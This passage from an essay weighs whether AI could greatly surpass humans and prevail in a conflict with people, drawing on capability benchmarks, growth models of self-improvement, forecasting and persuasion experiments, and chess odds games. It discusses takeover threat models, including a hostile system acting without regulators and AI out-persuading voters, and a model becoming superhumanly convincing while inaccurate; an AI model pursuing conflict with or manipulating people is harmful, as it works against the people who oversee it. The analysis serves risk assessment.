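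METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Ord explains that this is because the tasks only go up to 16 hours of human work.

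No particular time horizon marks human level. A skilled person can presumably finish most of the 16-hour tasks, since METR bases task lengths on how long people take to complete them, while a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of them. Still, models kept improving at this kind of work for three years, with no sign of a slowdown up to the last measurements.

Systems that saturate a test have reached the limit of what it can measure, but they may still be far from the limit of their own ability. A system that fails one in a thousand problems of the Tier 4 type has a 96% chance of getting all 43 right, so the test could hardly distinguish it from one that fails one in a million.

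Tests with an answer key are especially likely to stop measuring improvement near the human level, because the people who write them can include only problems that they or their colleagues have solved. AI scores on these tests would therefore rise steeply and then flatten just above the level of the best human experts, whether or not the systems had stopped improving. Chess doesn't have this problem because programs can play each other.

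Mathematicians can use unsolved problems instead. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step and so confirm that a result is correct. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have only just received the work and will have to judge how much of it is important.

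### Where nobody can check the answer

The blog post *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* predicts that AI will beat humans at any task with "sufficiently clear success criteria", though it allows that progress may still stall. The record so far supports this prediction well. The prediction does not cover tasks for which people cannot agree on what success is, or cannot recognise it in time to be useful.

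Developers do train models on such tasks, usually by asking people to compare answers, or by training a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The ceiling then depends on how well people can judge answers, which may be far better than they can produce them. Readers who could never write a great novel can often tell which of two novels is better, and an engineer can follow a proof she would not have found. But when judges can't tell a sound answer from a merely convincing one, the training rewards whichever is more convincing. A model could become superhuman at persuading people that it is right about economic policy while its accuracy stays at human level.

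Some tasks do have a right answer, but it takes a long time to learn what it is. A general finds out whether a war plan was good by fighting the war, once, and even then luck may have decided the outcome. A system could practise this 4.9 million times only in a simulation, and it would learn what wins in the simulation, which may not win a real war.

The abilities that would matter in a conflict between people and machines differ in how easily results can be checked. An attempt to break into a computer either works or it doesn't, so a model can practise hacking in much the same way as mathematics. A weapon design can be partly checked, by calculation and then by slower experiments. Long-range strategy against people who are adapting can hardly be checked at all. So we should expect machines to pass us first in technical abilities. The record from games isn't enough to support a forecast that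 they will be equally far ahead in strategy.

### The case for a stall

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself to a level far above ours. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a paper written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, he argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the computer industry doubled the capacity of its chips every two years, but the productivity of its research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad says that AI systems doing research would have the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

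He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a program's work becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth gets no faster, the whole job gets only ten times faster. And he warns against extrapolating steep curves. In a 1960 model, the world's population grew faster and faster until it became infinite in 2026, but the actual population is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad argues against a runaway explosion that leaves machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. This is a large concession, because the headroom claim needs only systems clearly better than the best humans, which might require only that much progress. His argument is a stronger objection to premise 4, that the gap will be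 wide enough to decide a conflict.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He says it would take many key innovations beyond larger language models, and points out that the systems that beat people at games and predicted the shapes of proteins have very little to do with language models. He wrote this on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's launch, so he was not relying on old results.

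Newport may be right that something important is missing, but his claim is hard to test because he doesn't name the innovations or explain how he counted them. People made similar remarks about mathematics, where models improved enormously once developers supplemented scaling with training on checkable answers. If his claim is correct, it shows a ceiling on only one method. The game programs he mentions are evidence that another method can go well past human level.

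### Good's feedback argument

The usual answer to Thorstad and Newport is that AI will do the research. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

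Good's argument starts from a machine that is already well above us, so it can't show that machines will pass the human level. Only a weaker version bears on whether AI would stall at that level. In that version, machines about as good as human researchers speed up the work because they are numerous and fast. Newport calls self-improvement a trope that people have been peddling since the 1960s, but the idea's age isn't evidence against it. Whether the machines could prevent a stall depends on whether the extra researchers would outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

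Ord sets this out with an equation from the economics of growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems, L the amount of research labour, and δ the productivity of each researcher. Then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β is Thorstad's effect, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Making the AI twice as efficient then doubles the number of researchers, so L is proportional to A and

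dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, and slows relative to an exponential if β is greater. The table shows how much the difference affects growth for a system whose efficiency starts at 1 and would double each year if its initial growth rate stayed constant.

| λ − β | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
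| 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| −0.25 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 27 |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 88 |

Thorstad's own example of computer chips supports Good. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, and the industry needed only 18 times as much research effort to keep that pace. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip capacity, there would have been far more of them than the work required, and progress would have accelerated. In terms of the equation, β is only about a fifth of λ. Evidence from the American economy as a whole supports the opposite conclusion. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also produced the chip figure, found that research productivity across the economy had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while the technology being improved had become only a few times more productive.

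Nobody knows which of these AI research more closely resembles. Growth never stops even in the worst row of the table, though, and Ord notes that a ceiling would require a different kind of equation. He also cautions that A measures efficiency, so a thousandfold gain would give us a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, which he calls a labour explosion. Those researchers would still have to find a way to make a better mind.

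The feedback has begun on a small scale. *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google system that sped up some of the company's AI training, including its own, by about 1%. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. That is Anthropic's own figure, and a computer can check code more easily than it can check choices about what to try or judgements about what a result means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had led the original projects rejected both results. These are only two cases, both from before Astra's release, so they are weak evidence. If judgement does remain the slow step, Thorstad's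 arithmetic about bottlenecks applies. Research in which judgement takes a tenth of the time could then become at most ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

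## Whether more intelligence keeps buying more power

A perfect chess player can't win from a hopeless position, and the best possible doctor can't treat a patient with a drug that nobody has made. Achievement can therefore reach a ceiling even where intelligence doesn't. Such a ceiling wouldn't affect premise 1, since machines could still become far more intelligent than people. But it would weaken premises 3 and 4, because the extra intelligence might gain them very little.

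Some people expect that each gain in intelligence eventually adds less power, because much of the world is unpredictable and clever reasoners soon run out of things they can work out. Others expect the same because anyone with a good idea still has to wait for experiments, materials and permission.

### What no reasoner could predict

Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome that no reasoner could predict from obtainable data. The roll of a fair die is a simple case. Chaotic systems are a less obvious one. They follow exact laws but remain unpredictable because any error in measuring their present state grows exponentially as the forecast extends further ahead.

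Take a toy atmosphere in which errors double every two days. A forecast that starts with an error of e₀, and becomes useless once the error reaches E, lasts for

T = 2 × log₂(E/e₀) days

If the thermometers are wrong by a tenth of a degree, and a forecast that is wrong by ten degrees is useless, then E/e₀ is 100 and the forecast lasts about 13 days. Better thermometers extend it as follows:

| Improvement in measurement | Days gained | Length of forecast |
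|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 days |
| 10 times | 7 | 20 days |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 33 days |
| 1 million times | 40 | 53 days |
| 1 trillion times | 80 | 93 days |

Making the instruments a thousand times more accurate extends the weather forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings and each doubling adds about two days. Better reasoning can't replace better measurements, so a superintelligence with the original instruments still couldn't make useful forecasts beyond 13 days.

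Real weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The real atmosphere may also be harder to predict than the toy model. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow so quickly that even near-perfect measurement might not extend the limit much.

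An agent doesn't always need a prediction to get what it wants. A farmer who can't know whether it will rain in five weeks can still build a barn in case it does. Unpredictability therefore limits an agent's power less than its foresight, especially if the agent has enough resources to prepare for several outcomes.

Elections and wars have no known equations, but forecasters can still measure how well they do. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the best probability anyone could reach from the available data is q, and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

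(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Skill reduces only the first term. Suppose q is 80% and a forecaster says 70%. The forecaster's expected score is 0.17, while a perfect reasoner's is 0.16. The ten-point error accounts for only 6% of the forecaster's score, and no one can reduce the remaining 0.16.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity rather than a separate species, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). In a passage quoted on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, they say there are few real-world mental tasks on which AI could far surpass people, as it did in chess. On many others, they expect that a high level of error is unavoidable and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

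They named two such tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both skills would matter a great deal in a conflict between people and machines. Unlike most claims about superintelligence, both predictions can be tested now.

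### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade as a job or as a sport. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

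The human side had plenty of help. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the proposals by vote. Each did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
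|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinion about 55% further than the elite debaters did, and about 40% further than the coached ones. No individual was more persuasive than AI. The best person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI systems in the same two studies averaged 13.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

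AI's lead seems to come from volume. AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect, whether or not the claims were accurate.

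This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. At equal length, the AI was no more persuasive than the best people, as we would expect if those people are near a limit. However, the researchers did not optimise the slowed-down AI for short messages, so it may not have been at its best. The effect also grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so returns diminished. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added about four points, and tripling them again might add about four more if people could read that many.

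But a persuader in a real argument doesn't have to write at human speed. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, so success counts even if it comes from bringing up three times as many facts. People have therefore turned out to be well below the limit of persuasion in text conversation, even if they are near it for a single short message.

*AI as Normal Technology*, however, made a narrower prediction, about persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments don't show that AI can talk people into doing so in any serious way, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.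 The effect on donations had vanished for both.

### Forecasting

Superforecasters, the best human forecasters, have long records of predictions that are much more accurate than other people's. The newspaper article on the Metaculus Cup describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups could read the same news, so most forecasters were far from the limit of what the data allowed. Only the superforecasters could plausibly be close to it.

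In October 2025, superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

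Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the test's 527 forecasters against those prices and found none that reliably beat them. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

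Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same new questions at the same time. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to what actually happened divided by the probability the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

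| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Equivalent shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. But the Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

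AI therefore forecasts about as well as the best humans. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple tools, and so far it has only matched them. The people in this comparison also have tools, since the Metaculus professionals use language models.

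There are two possible explanations for AI drawing level with humans. Both may have reached a limit set by irreducible uncertainty, or AI may be passing through the human level on its way up, as it did in Go. A few more seasons should help to decide between them. If the bots' scores stay near zero while the models behind them keep improving at mathematics and programming, Narayanan and Kapoor will have very good evidence for a floor set by that uncertainty. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to favor either explanation.

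There are signs that forecasts can become more accurate than those of the best people. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company thinks the systems' judgement is still generally worse than people's, and that they compensate by doing much more research (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026). That company's system read election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels for another. AI systems also have faults that look fixable, such as failing to open some web pages. If a system with worse judgement and obvious faults can tie with the best people, a system without those weaknesses should be able to do better.

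A strategist in a conflict needs to predict what would happen if she did one thing rather than another, which isn't quite what these contests test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought the systems worse than top superforecasters. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup also extend only about four months ahead.

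### Waiting for experiments, materials and institutions

According to the bottleneck argument, more intelligence produces better ideas, but the world can't use them any faster. People still have to grow the cells, build the factory, change the law and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to arrive over decades, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says that adoption happens at human speed. He notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He also argues that slow adoption slows invention, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which it can do only where people use it.

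Smith's July 2026 essay describes a world that fits this argument. He thinks machines are already smarter than people, yet productivity growth is only decent and employment hasn't been significantly disrupted. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions.

Clever planning can make some bottlenecks much less serious. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds, exactly one of which works, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 months on average, or 43 years. If she can test mixtures, she can put half the compounds in one dish, learn which half contains the right one, and repeat with that half, finishing in ten months. She can do even better by numbering the compounds in binary and preparing ten mixtures at the start, one for each digit, each containing the compounds with a 1 in that position. She can then run all ten tests at once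 and have the answer after one month.

No plan can do better than that. A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information, and picking one compound out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so even a superintelligence would need ten tests and a month. Still, clever planning has cut the time from 43 years to a month without making the cells grow any faster. Real experiments are messier, and nobody knows how close present laboratories are to the equivalent minimum. Intelligence could greatly speed up laboratories that work like the chemist testing one compound at a time, but would do little for those already near the minimum.

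Institutions are a weaker protection than the need to run experiments. A hospital waits years for approval of a new drug because the law requires it and patients could be harmed. A machine in conflict with people would have no reason to wait for a regulator. Most of the evidence for the bottleneck argument is the slow spread of AI through law-abiding businesses, which is a poor guide to how quickly a hostile system could act. Such a system would still need materials, energy, and people or machines to handle them.

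### Diminishing returns to intelligence itself

Smith also considers a more radical explanation, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. If so, better thinking would bring few benefits even without bottlenecks to delay them.

He relies mainly on François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests. Chollet regards intelligence as a ratio that measures how efficiently someone turns information into skill, and a ratio of that kind has a maximum. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is round enough. He grants that clever people are not quite at the maximum, and that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of those benefits from external tools.

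Chollet's maximum is plausible for learning from a few examples. People are very good at this, and even Hutter's ideal predictor has to make some mistakes before it has enough data. The other advantages are harder to dismiss, because notes and books help only a person who knows which one to consult. And a machine that wins a debate by writing five times as much as its human opponent has still won, even if it isn't more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

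Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier. Terence Tao, widely regarded as the greatest living mathematician, seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but Smith expects him to sound like a fairly smart, normal man when he talks about where to have lunch. It may be mathematically impossible to be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing lunch. This is probably right, but the argument seems to have limited reach because hardly anyone's security depends on tasks of that kind.

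Smith himself doesn't conclude that superintelligence would achieve little, partly because people can make more of it by building data centres, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. But adding more minds doesn't always improve results. Metaculus's team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Heylighen (2026) makes a more theoretical version of the argument in his August paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He writes that more computation greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proofs and chess, but that most decisions concern societies, markets and other people. More reasoning about these has diminishing returns, because "there is simply no unlimited supply of reliable information". For example, a system with crime statistics might find rough patterns in where crime occurs, but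 it couldn't predict who will commit which crime, or when, because nobody has minute-by-minute data on people's feelings and circumstances.

Heylighen applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. However often a system rewrites itself, it learns nothing about the world beyond the data it already has. He infers that knowledge will keep growing mainly through people and machines working together, using sensors, satellites and microscopes.

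He is right that a system can't think its way to facts it has never observed. He is less convincing when he says that no independent AI system could gather such facts on its own, since a capable system could operate the sensors or pay people to do so. He also sets a very high standard when he argues that no agent could remove every possible obstacle to its plans, from hurricanes to burrowing rodents. People can't do that either, yet they have driven other species off their land. To win a conflict, a machine would only need to deal with obstacles better than its opponents do.

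### What very able people show

Among people, we can measure whether extra intelligence brings extra success. Many people believe it stops helping above some threshold. Malcolm Gladwell spread this idea in *Outliers* (2008), quoting the psychologist Liam Hudson's claim that a scientist with an IQ of 130 is as likely to win a Nobel Prize as one with an IQ of 180.

The usual evidence is Lewis Terman's study, begun in the 1920s, of about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on the usual scale about 23 times as many people have an IQ between 120 and 140 as above 140. Even if each person in the higher group were ten times as likely to win, the lower group would produce about 70% of the two groups' winners.

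Better evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where Marc Keuschnigg and two colleagues (2023) compared the earnings of about 59,000 men with their scores on a military entrance test. Average ability rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. However, the test had only nine grades, and roughly the top 4% of men all received the highest, so it could not distinguish an IQ of 130 from one of 160. The study also shows only that extreme earners need not be extremely clever; extreme cleverness could still bring an advantage.

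The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that has followed very able children since the 1970s, tests the threshold more directly. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance exam, which was hard enough to separate the exceptional from the merely bright. In 2013, Harrison Kell and two colleagues reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156. Of these, 44% had doctorates by age 38, compared with roughly a quarter of participants from the top 1%, whose IQs start at about 135, and less than 2% of the general population. In another analysis, participants with higher scores produced more patents and scientific publications than lower-scoring participants with the same kind of degree.

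So the claim that IQ adds little above 130 is probably false for scientific achievement. The returns are modest, though. Most of the 320 have had successful careers without changing the world, and some of the difference in achievement may come from the schooling and attention that exceptional children receive.

We can learn little about minds outside the human range from either side's evidence. IQ is a ranking fitted to a bell curve, and the most intelligent of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so a figure such as 10,000 has no meaning. Everyone in these studies also has a brain of the same design, about the same number of working hours, and a career that depends on other people's cooperation. A machine might share none of these restrictions. Similarly, a researcher studying chimpanzees might find that better memory brings small and shrinking gains in the fruit they gather,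 but those results wouldn't show how much food a species could produce by farming.

### When a small lead is enough

These arguments all concern absolute returns, meaning how much more an agent achieves by being more intelligent. The outcome of a contest depends on what each side achieves relative to the other. An engineer who finishes an invention a week after her rival has achieved almost as much, but the rival gets the patent.

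Markets turn small differences in foresight into large differences in wealth. A trader who stakes a tenth of her money on each even-money bet and wins 55% of the time will typically multiply it about 150-fold over 1,000 bets, while one who wins half the time will slowly go broke. One developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, so luck probably played a part. Another company's AI had gained only 6% since June. Still, AI systems that only match the best human forecasters can apparently make money from everyone else.

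A small advantage can also decide a vote. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 34% for the most successful group of human persuaders. Suppose a million voters are evenly split in a referendum, and on the last day each campaign holds such conversations with 50,000 of the other side's supporters, one using AI and the other using those human persuaders. The campaign using AI would gain 24,000 voters and lose 17,000, winning by 507,000 votes to 493,000. Real voters would be harder to reach, and many would refuse to talk for 14 minutes. Still, a net gain of less than 1% of voters would decide this referendum, so low returns to intelligence would not by themselves keep the less intelligent side safe.

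## What it takes to beat a stronger opponent

Outwitting an opponent means achieving a goal despite resistance from someone who understands the situation better. A crowd that carries a chess champion out of the room hasn't outwitted her, because she understands chess better than they do, but not fighting. The difficulty also depends on the goal. A player who needs only a draw has an easier task than one who has to win, and people in a conflict with a machine might need only to keep what they have.

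### What a rating gap predicts

By the Elo formula, a chess player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect about 9% of the points, and one rated 1,200 points below can expect only 0.1%. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports a score of about 9%. Tang, a grandmaster, played 44 games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, and took four points from one win and six draws. If a weaker player's points came only from wins, someone 400 points behind would need seven or eight games for an even chance of at least one win, and someone 1,200 points behind would need almost 700.

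The formula is less reliable for wide rating gaps. Players 1,200 points apart hardly ever meet, so their ratings depend on chains of games against people in between. Suppose Ann is a ten-to-one favourite over Bob, Bob over Carol, and Carol over Dan. The formula multiplies the three odds and makes Ann a thousand-to-one favourite over Dan, though the two haven't played enough games to test that figure.

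When the rating gap is this large, accidents can also matter more than skill. In November 2025 the Leela project held 38 games against human players in Jerusalem, and one ended in a draw because a computer crashed. The half point from that draw is 1.3% of the 38 points available, more than ten times the score the formula predicts for a player 1,200 points behind.

### Losing without knowing how

Anyone who could predict all of a stronger player's moves could play them too, and would then be just as strong. But a weaker player who knows how often each side makes mistakes can still be confident of losing. Suppose each player makes 40 moves, and a club player makes a serious mistake on 5% of them and a master on 1%. The club player has an 87% chance of making at least one serious mistake, and the master has a 33% chance. The club player can't predict which move will be a mistake, because knowing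 that would be enough to avoid it.

Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a dialogue about Mr Humman, a small-town chess club player who believes he is in the top tier of players, within which nobody is really better than anyone else. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman named Tessa points out that International Masters are rated 2400 or higher, and that he would need a rating of 2330 to have a 40% chance against a player rated 2400.

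Humman loses. He thinks either player could have won until the master took his last rook, near the end, and he blames his loss on bad luck. The master had actually been holding back to give him a longer game to learn from. Humman admits that the master is faster, since he could see that for himself. But he noticed no ideas in the master's play that were new to him, so he concludes there weren't any.

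The dialogue describes well how a wide gap in skill looks to the weaker player. The loser sees familiar moves and what looks like bad luck at the end, so our inability to picture a better way of thinking is poor evidence that none exists. The dialogue is less convincing as an argument about superintelligence, because Humman is too foolish to represent serious critics and Tessa can look up a rating based on games between people. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, so confidence that we would lose has to rest on other evidence, such as the machine's results at tasks that resemble parts of the conflict.

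Humman also proposes that he and the master play as a team, each covering the other's weaknesses. The master tells him that he is unlikely to have any useful advice about chess. A large group of weaker players can do better than Humman would alone, but it can still lose. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several young experts. He won in 62 moves, though he said he had never put so much effort into one game. Humanity would probably organise itself better than an online vote, but people who each have worse judgement than their opponent won't necessarily surpass it by working together.

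### Games with a low ceiling

Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both sides play correctly. A child can learn to play correctly in an afternoon by watching for lines to complete, lines to block and squares that threaten two lines at once. Even a superintelligence could not then beat the child, because the child knows an adequate reply to every move.

A low ceiling protects the weaker side only if the weaker side can reach it. Perfect play in draughts also leads to a draw, but hardly anyone can play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who lost only a handful of games in about four decades, probably came closest. In 1992 he beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. An ordinary club player would have lost heavily to Chinook, even though both faced the same ceiling.

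### Starting ahead

A chess player can give an opponent odds by starting without one of the pieces. A knight is usually valued at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. Leela bots that give odds had played more than a million games by December 2025, and the table shows some of their results against strong players.

| Human side | Date | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Human points | Leela's points |
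|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 7 | 3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 3 | 15 |
| Awonder Liang | 2024 | Knight | Rapid and blitz | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9 | 22 |
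| Jeffery Xiong | 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20 | 14 |

Grandmasters used to beat strong chess programs comfortably when the program started without a knight. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes winning a rapid match convincingly against Komodo, despite losing the first game after a blunder. Navara beat Leela just as clearly. The Leela project then trained a network specifically for games in which it starts a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that it scored 14 wins, two draws and two losses against Lenderman. The best previous result by a program in official matches with this handicap was Komodo's record of three wins, eight draws and ten losses. The handicap was the same, but the program had become much better at playing a piece down against opponents who make mistakes.

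Extra time helps the human. Liang, rated 2687, was the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from a program, according to the forum announcement *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Based on the figures in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), all six of his losses came in the ten games where each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move. In the four slower games, he won one and drew three.

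Benjamin was 60 years old and rated more than 200 points below Liang, but he had an hour for each game and won the match. According to *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, he won the first two games by keeping the position closed, with the pawns locked symmetrically. Chess programs have long been weak in such positions. Once he led the match, he took draws even in games where he was ahead.

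Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the games in which the chess engine Leela started without a rook, against players rated from 1900 to 2463. The humans won five, drew eight and lost 18. The winners simplified the position until they reached an endgame they could win, and a checking program rated every winner's play at least 97% accurate. Some players who lost still scored 90% to 92%. Leela won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. This suggests that, in general, a side with more resources but less skill should simplify the contest whenever it can.

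The Jerusalem report estimates that at slow time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with a rook's head start, and a player rated about 2600 with a knight's. VnExpress puts Leela's normal strength above 3600. On those figures, an extra rook makes up for a gap of about 1,200 points and raises the weaker side's expected score from 0.1% to 50%. The comparison is rough, like any between a program's rating and a person's, and Leela was playing at blitz speed on a home computer. The rook made up for less when the humans played blitz too. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, mostly in games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, Leela performed at 2909 without the rook, a drop of only about 700 points.

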